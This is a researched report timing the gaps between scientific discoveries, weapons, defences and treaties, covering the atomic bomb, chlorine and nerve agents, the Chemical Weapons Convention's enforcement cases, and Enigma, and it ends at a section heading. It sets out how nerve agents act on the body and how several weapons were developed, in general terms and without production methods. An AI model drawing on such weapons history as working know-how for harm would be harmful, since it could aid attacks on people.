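# How Long Weapons, Countermeasures and Controls Have Taken to Follow Scientific Discoveries

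## What counts as a discovery, a weapon, a countermeasure and a control

Nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones, was discovered in a Berlin laboratory in December 1938. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima on 6 August, according to *The Trinity Test*, a history from the US Department of Energy's information office (OSTI). This is the usual example of how fast science can turn into a weapon, because it took only about six and a half years to get from a puzzling result in chemistry to a working bomb.

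Discoveries in physics, chemistry, mathematics, radio, biology and computing have led to weapons, and those weapons have led people to develop defences and laws. How long each step took depends on how its start and end are defined. For the atomic bomb, different definitions give six and a half, twelve or forty-nine years.

Medical researchers had the same problem timing the path from research to treatment. Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found 23 papers that quantified such delays but could compare few of them, because the papers used different start and end points. One gave three years, from a drug's patent to the new drug. Another gave 306 years for the electrocardiogram, from a first publication to the clinical advance. Three estimates agreed on 17 years, a figure now widely repeated, but *How long does biomedical research take?*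 points out that they covered different, though overlapping, parts of the process. Slote Morris and colleagues concluded that understanding lags requires first agreeing on definitions and measures.

### Four dates and three intervals

Every weapon here has up to four dates.

The discovery date, D, is the day someone made or published the finding that made the weapon conceivable. Many such findings are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses (fission is also used in power plants). For these, D also marks the start of the peaceful technology.

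Weaponization means turning a finding into a device or method that works as a weapon. Its date, W, is the date of the first successful test or the first use. The definition includes methods because a way of breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program is not a device.

A countermeasure is a technical defence, fielded at scale, that substantially reduces the harm the weapon does. C is the date it reaches that scale. A control is a binding national or international rule that restricts making, holding or using the weapon, and L (for law) is its date.

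Three subtractions follow:

- uptake lag = W − D
- defence gap = C − W
- control gap = L − W

Both gaps are measured from W, so the defence gap plus the uptake lag gives the total time from discovery to defence, C − D. That sum is valid only if both parts use the same W. Slote Morris and colleagues found a similar problem in one of the 17-year estimates, which added up averages from separate studies. One of those studies had found a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range changed the total from 17 years to between 17 and 23.

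Either gap can be negative. If states ban a weapon ten years before anyone builds it, the control gap is −10 years. If soldiers already carry equipment that protects them from a weapon when it first appears, the defence gap is negative. A negative gap means only that the ban or defence came before the weapon, not that it worked. When a weapon comes into use after a ban, somebody has broken the ban, found a way round it or never joined it. A gap can also still be open. If nobody has fielded a defence that meets the definition by 2026, the defence gap is at least the number of years since W.

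### Where to start counting

Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (2020) says the bomb's origin is hard to pinpoint and offers three candidates: the discovery of fission in 1938, Einstein's equation relating mass and energy in 1905, and Henri Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity in 1896. A timeline from the Atomic Heritage Foundation includes several more. The uptake lag to the July 1945 test varies widely depending on which starting point is used.

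| Starting point | Date | Years to the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Becquerel discovers radioactivity | 1896 | 49 |
| Einstein relates mass to energy | 1905 | 40 |
| Chadwick discovers the neutron | 1932 | 13 |
| Szilard conceives a neutron chain reaction | 12 September 1933 | 11.8 |
| Fermi's team splits uranium without realising it | May 1934 | 11.2 |
| Hahn and Strassmann find barium in irradiated uranium | December 1938 | 6.6 |
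| Joliot's group publishes on the neutrons that fission releases | 22 April 1939 | 6.2 |

Some discoveries are hard to date. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn held that discovering a new kind of thing requires both noticing that something is there and understanding what it is. *Scientific Discovery*, a paper that defends his view, calls these the discovery-that and the discovery-what. When theory comes first, as it did with the Higgs boson, the discovery can more or less be dated to the observation. When the observation comes first, the discovery extends over a period, and Kuhn would date the discovery of oxygen no more precisely than 1774 to 1777.

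Fission is a clear case of observation preceding theory. *Lise Meitner and the Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Scientific American, 1998) notes that no physical theory had predicted it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack objected that September that the nucleus might have broken into pieces, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Segrè, who took part in the Rome experiments, counted almost five years before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann realised what the neutrons had been doing (*The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, 1989).

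Sources disagree even on the day fission was discovered. The Nation's *December 17, 1938* dates it to the 17th, while the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry's *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, which draws on Hahn's notebooks, dates it to the 19th. Hahn submitted the paper on the 21st. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out on the 24th that the nucleus had split, and their explanation, *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939), appeared in *Nature* on 11 February. These dates span 56 days, about 2 per cent of the uptake lag for the bomb, so the choice among them hardly affects that result. For a software flaw, which an attacker may exploit within days, the same uncertainty would be larger than the lag itself.

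The choice between 1896, 1933 and 1938 matters, so this report uses the same rule for every weapon. It counts from the finding that made the weapon conceivable to specialists, and names any serious rival date. A practical test is whether several people in the field independently arrived at the weapon or its working principle on hearing of the finding.

Fission passes this test easily. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, names only two people who had thought of a neutron chain reaction before fission was known, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard in 1933 and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934. After the news broke in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. Hans Bethe, who later worked on the bomb, recalled that physicists meeting early that year all agreed a nuclear explosive was possible.

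Radioactivity does not meet the test for a discovery. Specialists in the 1920s knew that atoms held enormous energy, and an editor at Science News wrote in 1923 that all elements had such stores "if we only know how to release it," but nobody knew how. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, still dismissed talk of exploiting its energy as "moonshine".

Szilard's idea is harder to set aside as a starting point. He considered bombs from the beginning, and in July 1934 he filed a patent application that described explosions and the concept of a critical mass. The British War Office turned down his patents in 1935, but the Admiralty accepted them in 1936. So at least one specialist had conceived of the weapon five years before the discovery of fission, though he knew of no reaction that would make it work. The year 1933 is the better start for measuring how early a warning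 was possible. An uptake lag measures how fast a field can act on an open finding, so 1938 is the better start here, with the 12-year figure counted from 1933 kept as an alternative.

The rule can only be applied in hindsight, because it includes a finding only if a weapon followed. It leaves out findings that looked just as ominous but never led to a weapon.

The figure of six and a half years also covers only the first country to succeed, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical state or a small group would take. By Ord's count, all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, and only the United States had one before the war ended. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that the physics of fission has been textbook knowledge for nearly a century, and that only nine nations have ever built a nuclear weapon because the materials are scarce and controllable.

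### Where to stop counting

W is the date of a weapon's first test or first use, whichever came first, with a note of which it was. For the bomb, the two dates are 21 days apart. For other weapons, they can be years apart, because a state may test a weapon and then store it, or may first try it on an enemy.

C marks the point when people have fielded a defence at scale, because a vaccine still in a clinical trial protects only the volunteers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, gives some idea of how long military hardware takes. Builders formally began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. These examples are weapons, but for a defence that needs similar engineering, counting to the prototype would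 make the gap ten years shorter. Researchers are tempted to stop counting at an early milestone because early milestones leave better records. Of the studies that Slote Morris and colleagues reviewed, only one followed an idea all the way into practice.

Whether a defence "substantially reduces the harm" is a judgement, and no single percentage would suit gas, ciphers and germs. Defences also become less effective as attackers adapt, so C marks the first time a defence met the standard.

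A control has at least three possible dates: when governments sign a treaty, when it comes into force and, in some cases, when inspectors can check whether anyone is obeying it. L is the second of these, the day a rule becomes binding. Signature is too loose a standard, because a signed treaty may wait years for enough states to ratify it. Verification is too strict, because very few controls would qualify. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but just two major ones in all other fields of arms control since 1945: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. Where signature came much earlier, or verification came much later or never, this should be noted beside the number.

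Controls can also end. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that a nuclear arms treaty with Russia expired in February 2026. A control gap is measured only up to the first binding rule, so it does not show whether a control later ended.

### Why defences and laws have separate dates

This report dates countermeasures and controls separately because each can work without the other. A gas mask still protects against an enemy who breaks a treaty, and a treaty can restrain the use of a weapon that no mask stops. Engineers and manufacturers produce countermeasures, while legislators and diplomats produce controls, and nothing ensures that the two arrive together. A single date for both would hide the cases in which one arrived decades before the other, or in which only one arrived at all.

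Generous and colleagues separate prevention from defence when they list what followed the atomic bomb. They count non-proliferation and arms control agreements as prevention, and missile defence, bunkers and the US interstate highway system as defence. They place deterrence, the threat of retaliation, between the two. This report doesn't date deterrence, because it is neither a technical defence that reduces the damage a weapon does nor a binding rule. The omission matters for nuclear weapons, because deterrence has been central to defence doctrine. A long defence gap in the nuclear case therefore doesn't mean that governments were doing nothing.

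Countermeasures and controls depend on each other. In 1989 a US government assessment of how to verify START, a treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic nuclear arms, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites the assessment to support the point that a treaty's safety depends partly on response time. A state that can respond quickly can accept a treaty with weaker inspections.

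### Why people compile these intervals now

Much of the recent interest comes from people who work on artificial intelligence. Katja Grace studied Szilard's foresight for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly to check whether the familiar story was true. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New report*, she also wanted to see whether it held lessons for AI. Ord wrote his history of the bomb with similar aims and warned readers not to treat it as a map. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions, including time scale.

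The reason is a concern that AI could speed up some steps more than others. If AI shortens research, each step has a speed-up factor, the number of times faster it runs than it did historically, and dividing the old interval by that factor gives the new one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a scenario in which the last hundred years of technology are compressed into ten, and puts the discovery of fission and the first bomb test around 200 days apart (a tenth of the true interval is nearer 240). Human decisions would not speed up in proportion, because people would still need time to think and institutions would keep to their schedules. In the notation above, W − D falls to a tenth of its length, while L − W may stay the same.

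Generous and colleagues describe the same thing as two clocks, one for defence programmes and one for science. They say planners have relied on the clocks running together, and that AI will put them out of step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that institutions may not speed up and that capabilities could outrun safeguards, but adds that rapid progress might also spur reform and that better forecasting could help people adapt.

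The baseline depends on urgency, though. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how medicine's usual 17 years could shrink to 17 months for a vaccine, and part of its explanation is that people can do extraordinary things in an extreme crisis. The bomb was built during a war, so its six and a half years also reflect the urgency of the 1940s as well as the difficulty of the physics. Dividing that time by ten assumes that the next builders will be in as much of a hurry.

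## Chemical weapons, from chlorine in 1915 to nerve agents

A chemical weapon harms people through the toxic properties of a substance, not through blast or fragments. The first large-scale chemical attack took place on 22 April 1915, when German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Chemists had known about chlorine for 141 years by then. British soldiers had a workable hood against it about two months after the attack.

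Tabun, the first nerve agent, went from a laboratory accident to a munitions factory within six years. A full medical defence took much longer, and no army used a nerve agent in battle until 1984.

### An old chemical in a new war

Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, made chlorine in 1774 and noted its suffocating smell. John Davy, a British chemist, made phosgene in 1812. According to Time's September 1939 article *Science and War*, armies used 36 gases in the First World War, all of them already known to chemists. Many had peaceful uses. The article called their use in battle a "manufacturing problem" rather than a scientific one.

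The wait for industrial production accounts for most of the long delay between Scheele's discovery of chlorine and its use as a weapon. Scheele had shown that the gas was dangerous, but he had only a flask of it, far less than the tonnes an army needed. During the nineteenth century factories began making chlorine in bulk for bleaching, and by the end of the 1880s German firms could ship it as a liquid in steel cylinders. They did this for commercial reasons. When the German army looked for a gas to use, the chemical industry already had the product, the containers and the trained staff.

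The idea of using chlorine as a weapon was also much older than 1915. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a New York schoolteacher named John Doughty urged the War Department to fill shells with chlorine, but nothing came of it. One test for a starting date is whether several specialists saw the weapon on hearing of the finding. Fission passed easily, but the discovery of chlorine in 1774 does badly. Counting from Doughty's letter would cut the uptake lag to 53 years, but 1774 is the better start because Doughty relied on no later discovery about the gas's effects on people.

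The last step took only months. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* attributes the timing to the enormous extent of the war, a developed chemical industry, and armies that were short of conventional ammunition and stuck in trenches. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) traces the project to September 1914, when the German military suggested using by-products of explosives manufacture as weapons. The chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, set up a commission. Fritz Haber, the chemist whose ammonia synthesis still underlies fertiliser production, later joined it and pressed for chlorine.

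Seven months passed between that suggestion and the attack at Ypres. In that time, one attack failed at Bolimów on the Eastern Front on 31 January 1915, when 18,000 shells filled with an irritant had little effect in the cold. At Ypres the gas caused a panic, and the Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns. Falkenhayn had seen the attack mainly as cover for moving troops east, so he had no reserves ready to exploit the breach.

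### The ban that came first

Using gas this way was arguably already illegal. Governments at the 1899 Hague peace conference had declared that they would not use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration took effect on 4 September 1900, more than fourteen years before Ypres.

German officials and others who defended gas after the war argued that the declaration covered projectiles, not cylinders. According to Friedrich and colleagues, some also argued that the Hague rules did not cover gas released from fixed installations, or that military necessity excused a breach. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* describes a further weakness in the declaration, which bound its parties only in wars among themselves and stopped binding them as soon as a state outside the agreement joined in. The United States had not ratified it, so on a strict reading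 the declaration lapsed in April 1917 at the latest, when the Americans entered the war.

These arguments are weaker than they look, because the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 also produced a general ban on poison and poisoned weapons. Every major power ratified it, and it made no exception for gas released from cylinders. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* notes that hardly anyone disputed that the gases were poison. Governments used the loopholes to justify their use of gas, but the loopholes were probably not the reason they used it.

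The rule did little to restrain Britain once Germany had broken it. The cabinet approved retaliation after several meetings, and the army released chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres. The wind was almost calm, and the British suffered 2,639 casualties from their own gas in the first three days, seven of them fatal.

### Gas against masks, 1915 to 1918

Canadian troops with only improvised protection held most of their line against a second chlorine attack on 24 April. By 3 May, eleven days after the first attack, the British army was issuing pads of cotton wool wrapped in muslin. A better pad followed that month, soaked in chemicals that absorb chlorine and tied on with black veiling. It did not work very well, and Yorkshire soldiers wrote home that the gas had nearly choked and blinded them.

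In June the army issued 2.5 million hoods, which were flannel bags with eyepieces, treated with the same kind of chemicals and tucked into the collar. A driver who wore one through a gas attack that month reported that the respirators "kept us all right". Harold Hartley, a chemist who became a senior British gas officer, later claimed that the troops were protected within three weeks of Ypres, but the letters from May suggest that this is too early. June 1915 is a safer date for the countermeasure, which makes the defence gap for chlorine about two months.

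*Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a review of the medical literature, reports that phosgene killed a larger share of its victims than chlorine did. Victims often seemed stable at first, and then their lungs filled with fluid. The British expected the Germans to use phosgene and issued an improved hood before the attack came on 19 December 1915, so the defence gap for phosgene on the British front was slightly negative.

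The hoods were unpleasant to wear, and in 1916 the army switched to the small box respirator, a mask joined by a rubber tube to a filter containing charcoal. Every British soldier had one by January 1917. Charcoal traps many gases, so the army no longer needed a new chemical treatment for each gas.

Attackers then tried to exploit weaknesses in how soldiers used their masks. Sudden, dense bombardments caught men before they could put their masks on, and one German division blamed its heavy losses on this. In 1917 Germany also introduced compounds that caused violent sneezing, although troops with good mask discipline could reduce their effect.

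Masks did not fully protect soldiers from mustard gas, which was first used near Ypres in July 1917. It blisters skin, injures eyes, and stays on the ground and on clothing. Army doctors described 67 of the earliest cases in a report that summer. The military kept the report from publication until Stack, Coombs and Rolfe (1920) included it in a longer paper, *Poisoning by "Mustard" Gas*. According to extracts in *Wisdom from the past*, 53 of the 67 men, or 79 per cent, had used their gas helmets. The figure shows that a man could wear a mask and still be badly hurt, but not how many others masks had saved, because all 67 men were already in hospital. When the war ended, sixteen months after the gas was first used, no army had protective clothing that ordinary infantry could fight in for long.

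The number of gas casualties is uncertain. *Trauma-toxicology*, a medical review, gives about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million other casualties from some 125,000 tons of chemicals. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) puts the number of victims at half a million. The Russian figures, which historians dispute, probably explain part of the difference. On the higher count, about 6.5 per cent of those gassed died, and gas caused roughly 1 per cent of the war's military deaths. Artillery shells caused about 85 per cent of gas casualties, though cylinder attacks are better remembered.

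The two-month defence gap applies only to Britain. Germany's first large-scale poison gas attack on Russia came on 31 May 1915. Vladimir Ipatieff, the chemist who ran Russia's chemical war effort, claimed that it poisoned seven or eight thousand men in one night and killed most of them. Russia had the same warning from Ypres as everyone else, but its factories and ministries were slow to produce effective masks, and heavy losses continued. Any country with good chemists could design a mask in weeks, but getting one to every soldier depended on industry and administration.

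### Tabun, and a secret kept until 1945

Gerhard Schrader was looking for new insecticides at the German chemical company IG Farben in Leverkusen when, on 23 December 1936, he made a phosphorus compound that was extremely poisonous to people. It later became known as tabun. *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors* recounts how a spilled drop gave him constricted pupils, a headache and difficulty breathing. A German ordinance of 1935 required the company to report such findings to the War Office. In May 1937 Schrader sent the army a sample and demonstrated the compound, and the army classified the work.

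The discovery could be dated earlier. Chemists had made a compound with the same action on the body as early as 1854, as *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use* explains, but nobody recognised how toxic it was until around 1940, so it could not have made a weapon conceivable in 1854. A stronger candidate is 1932, when Willy Lange and Gerda von Krueger, two chemists in Berlin, reported that the vapour of a related compound had affected their breathing and vision. Neither they nor their readers turned this into a weapon, so this report keeps December 1936 as the discovery date. The 1938 date in *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* fits sarin better than tabun.

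Schrader's team made sarin, which is more toxic than tabun, in 1938. The chemist Richard Kuhn discovered soman in 1944. Germany began producing tabun in 1942 at a large factory in Dyhernfurth, Silesia, now in Poland. *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* estimates that wartime Germany made at least 12,000 tons of tabun, but only 60 tons of sarin and 3 tons of soman.

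Industry had been making chlorine for generations when an army asked for it, but tabun was a new substance. Learning to manufacture it and building the plant took up most of the five to six years after its discovery. The military learned of the discovery within months, though, because the law required the company to report it.

The Allies knew nothing of Germany's nerve agents until April 1945, when their troops captured munitions filled with tabun and chemists took them apart. In September 1939, almost three years after tabun was discovered, Time reported that a secret "supergas" seemed unlikely because chemists had thoroughly explored the possible compounds. During the war, British scientists studied DFP, a poisonous phosphorus compound less dangerous than the German agents.

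### How nerve agents work, and what stops them

A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical messenger, acetylcholine. An enzyme called acetylcholinesterase then breaks the messenger down within milliseconds, and the muscle relaxes. Nerve agents attach to the enzyme and block it, so the messenger accumulates and the signal does not stop.

The pupils shrink, fluid fills the mouth and airways, and muscles twitch and then stop responding. Those who die usually suffocate, because of the fluid, the failure of the breathing muscles and the loss of the brain's signals to them. Insects depend on the same messenger and enzyme, so chemists looking for insecticides kept finding substances that could kill people.

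Doctors had used atropine, a drug from deadly nightshade, long before anyone made the nerve agent tabun. Atropine occupies the sites where acetylcholine acts on glands, airways and the heart, so the excess acetylcholine caused by tabun has less effect. This dries up secretions and opens the airways. But the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine stays blocked, and atropine does little for paralysed muscles.

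In the mid-1950s, chemists in the United States and Britain developed oximes, which remove the nerve agent from the enzyme and let the enzyme work again. The bond between agent and enzyme gradually becomes permanent, within minutes in the case of soman, and oximes must act before then. They also work rather poorly against tabun. Armies therefore give soldiers injectors to use on themselves at the first symptoms, along with masks and protective clothing to keep the dose down.

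The war between Iran and Iraq was the first battlefield test of these defences. *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* reports that Iraq used tabun at Majnoon Island in February 1984, poisoning several thousand people, more than 300 of whom died within 30 minutes. It attributes the much higher death rate in the early years of the war to a lack of protective equipment, atropine and oximes. Iraq also changed its agents and tactics, so the later fall in the death rate may not be due to the defences alone, though the pharmacology predicts such a fall.

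### Why Germany did not use tabun

Germany lost the Second World War without using the thousands of tons of tabun it had stockpiled. Historians have attributed this to Hitler's experience of being gassed in 1918, international law, the practical drawbacks of gas and fear of retaliation.

The personal explanation is the weakest. Hitler was temporarily blinded near the end of the First World War, apparently by mustard gas, and may well have disliked the weapon. But his government murdered vast numbers of people with gas, so it is hard to believe he had a general horror of it.

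The legal explanation rests on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poisonous gases and similar liquids and materials in war. It came into force on 8 February 1928, and Germany ratified it the next year. When the war began, Hitler promised not to use gas. But the Protocol did not stop Italy, which was also a party, from using mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Hitler broke many other agreements. The Protocol also left states free to make and store gas, and many of them, including Britain, reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first.

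Practical drawbacks explain fairly well why Germany did not use gas in the early years of the Second World War. Contaminated ground would have hindered its own fast-moving army, which relied heavily on horses that were difficult to protect. Germany also had little tabun before 1942, and many officers had been unimpressed with gas in the First World War. By 1944, however, Germany had stocks of tabun and was on the defensive, so contaminated ground would have hindered the attackers instead.

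Germany no longer controlled the air. Allied bombers could reach almost any German city, and the Allies held large stocks of mustard gas and phosgene. Winston Churchill had publicly warned in May 1942 that Britain would answer a gas attack on the Soviet Union with gas. Otto Ambros, a chemist and manager at IG Farben, reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had nerve agents as well. He was wrong, but his advice would have made retaliation look even worse. Much of this testimony comes from Germans who spoke after the war and had reason to present themselves as a restraining influence.

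Fear of retaliation fits the wider pattern best. Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China from 1937 and Iraq in the 1980s all used gas against opponents who could not, at least at first, retaliate with it. The main European enemies in the Second World War were all able to retaliate, and none used gas on the battlefield against another in any sustained way. Law may have helped by marking gas as a separate category, so that each side knew what would provoke a response, but it does not seem to have been enough without the threat of retaliation.

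### The intervals for chlorine and tabun

| | Chlorine | Tabun |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery date (D) | 1774 | 23 December 1936 |
| Working weapon (W) | 22 April 1915, first large-scale use | 1942, factory production |
| Countermeasure (C) | June 1915 | mid-1950s at the earliest |
| Control (L) | 4 September 1900 | 8 February 1928 |
| Uptake lag (W − D) | 141 years | 5 to 6 years |
| Defence gap (C − W) | about 2 months | at least 13 years |
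| Control gap (L − W) | −14.6 years | about −14 years |

Some of the choices behind the tabun column are debatable. Schrader's 1937 demonstration confirmed that tabun was poisonous, but not that it worked in a shell or a bomb. The army's first successful field test took place between then and 1942, so the uptake lag was at most five to six years. If the end point were first use in battle, the lag would be 47 years.

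The defence gap is even less certain. A charcoal mask from the early 1940s would probably have stopped much of the vapour, and by that measure the gap is negative. But nerve agents can also enter through the skin, and the Allies could not train medics or stock atropine for a threat they had not heard of. The 13-year figure runs to the first oxime drugs and is a minimum, because armies took longer to issue them widely. Iranian soldiers still lacked them in 1984.

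The table dates control from the first rule that plausibly covered each weapon. For tabun, the Geneva Protocol is the natural choice because its wording covered liquids and gas released from cylinders. Using the earlier Hague ban on poison instead would make tabun's control gap about −42 years. With either choice, the law came before both weapons, but it did not prevent the use of chlorine in 1915 or Iraq's use of tabun in 1984.

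These figures are for the first state to build each weapon, and others took far longer. The first non-state group to use sarin was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, in the mid-1990s, more than half a century after Schrader's team made it. *A complete, evidence-based review on novichok poisoning* reports 12 deaths and 5,500 injuries from the sect's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

### V agents and Novichoks

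Pesticide research led to nerve agents a second time in the early 1950s. Ranajit Ghosh, a chemist working in Britain, prepared an insecticide called amiton in 1952. Researchers in Sweden and Germany were studying similar compounds for farming or medicine. Amiton proved too poisonous for agriculture, and military chemists took over the work. They produced the V agents, a family of compounds that evaporate slowly and pass easily through the skin.

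The timing resembles tabun's. *Computational enzymology for degradation of chemical warfare agents* dates the V agents to 1955 and large-scale American production of VX, the best known of them, to 1961. Counting from amiton, the uptake lag is three years to the new class and nine to large-scale production. This time, defenders already knew how the poison worked and had atropine, and the first oximes appeared at about the same time as the first V agents. They still had to protect the whole body, as they had with mustard gas.

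Nobody can time the Novichok group of nerve agents in the same way, because Soviet chemists developed them in secret from the 1970s and there is no published finding to count from. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, revealed its existence in 1992. The public learned far more in March 2018, when, according to the British government, Russian operatives used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, later died from exposure to it. In 2020 a nerve agent from the same group nearly killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader.

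In November 2019, states added Novichoks to the official lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that now governs these weapons. The change took effect in June 2020, about 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure but only 27 months after Salisbury. The treaty's ban already covered Novichoks, but the lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors check.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its breaches

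The Hague declaration and the Geneva Protocol covered only the use of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993, also forbids making and holding them. It came into force on 29 April 1997, 82 years after Ypres and about 55 years after Germany began producing tabun in quantity. These intervals, rather than the negative ones in the table, apply if a control must cover possession and allow for inspection.

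The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts if someone intends to use its toxicity to harm people, except for a few permitted purposes such as domestic riot control. This definition avoids the problem with the 1899 wording, which described one method and left out others. It also covers molecules that no chemist has made, including those a drug-discovery model generated in a 2022 experiment.

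A recent case tested the breadth of that definition. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine has been known for decades, and chemists once studied it as a possible painkiller. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty, and its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) confirmed that any such poisoning would fall under the Convention, whether the toxin came from a frog or a laboratory. The treaty on biological weapons may also apply.

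Destroying the declared stockpiles took 26 years. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. The declared stockpiles did not include the weapons that Japan's army left in China before 1945. *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Japan has missed four deadlines for clearing them. The current plan ends in 2027.

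Syria is the clearest case of a false declaration. It joined the Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, and by March 2026 they had resolved only 7 of 26 outstanding issues. By then, the OPCW estimated that over 100 sites might have played some part in the programme.

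The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 gave inspectors access they had never had. In May 2026 they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. The new government amended the old declaration in June, and inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* calls this the first such destruction in the country since 2014. But the bombs were empty, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*, and 19 issues remained open.

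Even with Syrian cooperation, the record has been hard to reconstruct. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which they had asked the authorities to keep in place. Officials told them that the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The same month, OPCW investigators attributed a chemical attack on the town of Kafr Zeita to Assad's air force. They said they had reasonable grounds to believe that one of its helicopters had dropped a cylinder there in October 2016, more than nine years earlier.

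In Ukraine the dispute is over CS, a tear gas. The Convention allows police to use it but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare. According to Western intelligence findings described in Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, Russian forces were using CS to drive soldiers out of trenches and into gunfire, and this kind of use is one reason for the ban. Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed CS in samples from a Ukrainian trench that, by Kyiv's account, a Russian drone had hit in September 2024. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

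The laboratory result identifies the substance, but the attribution to Russia rests on Ukraine's own investigation. The much larger totals also come from Ukraine, whose foreign ministry has counted 14,189 incidents since February 2023, with 3,664 soldiers seeking medical help, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). The British government finds Ukraine's report credible. In November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, it called on the OPCW to identify those responsible. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union made a similar demand.

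The OPCW cannot name the perpetrators of chemical attacks on its own initiative. In 2018 member states gave it a standing mandate to do so in Syria, but they would have to take a separate decision for any other country, including Sudan, where chemical attacks have been alleged during the civil war. As of March 2026 the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more there.

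## Codebreaking, from Enigma to quantum computers

Codebreaking is reading enciphered messages without the key. A codebreaker can copy a radio message and read it without leaving a trace, whereas soldiers at Ypres knew within minutes that gas was reaching them. Polish mathematicians broke Enigma, the German military's cipher machine, in the winter of 1932–33, and German forces were still using it when they surrendered in May 1945.

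With quantum computers, the countermeasure may arrive before the weapon. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer break the most common kinds of public-key encryption, which protect much of the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued replacements in August 2024, before anyone had shown they could build such a machine.

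### How Enigma enciphered a letter

An Enigma looked like a typewriter with 26 lamps behind the keys. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, where cables swapped some pairs of letters, and then through three rotors. Each rotor was a disc with 26 contacts on each side and irregular wiring between them. A reflector at the far end sent the current back through the rotors and the plugboard by another path, and a lamp showed the cipher letter. Each keypress also turned the right-hand rotor by one place, so pressing the same key again usually gave a different letter.

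The reflector let the same machine encipher and decipher. If A became Q at a given setting, then Q became A, so the recipient could decipher a message by setting up his machine the same way and typing in the cipher text. The reflector also prevented any letter from being enciphered as itself.

*Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a US National Security Agency history, puts the theoretical number of ciphering possibilities at 3 × 10¹¹⁴. Most of that comes from the ways to wire a rotor, but the Germans rarely changed the wiring. Anyone who knew the wiring still faced 105,456 rotor settings (six orders for the three rotors, times 26 × 26 × 26 positions) and, with six cables, about 100 billion plugboard arrangements, far too many to try by hand. Counting letter frequencies, the usual way to break a cipher, didn't help because Enigma produced all the letters about equally often.

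### The repeated key

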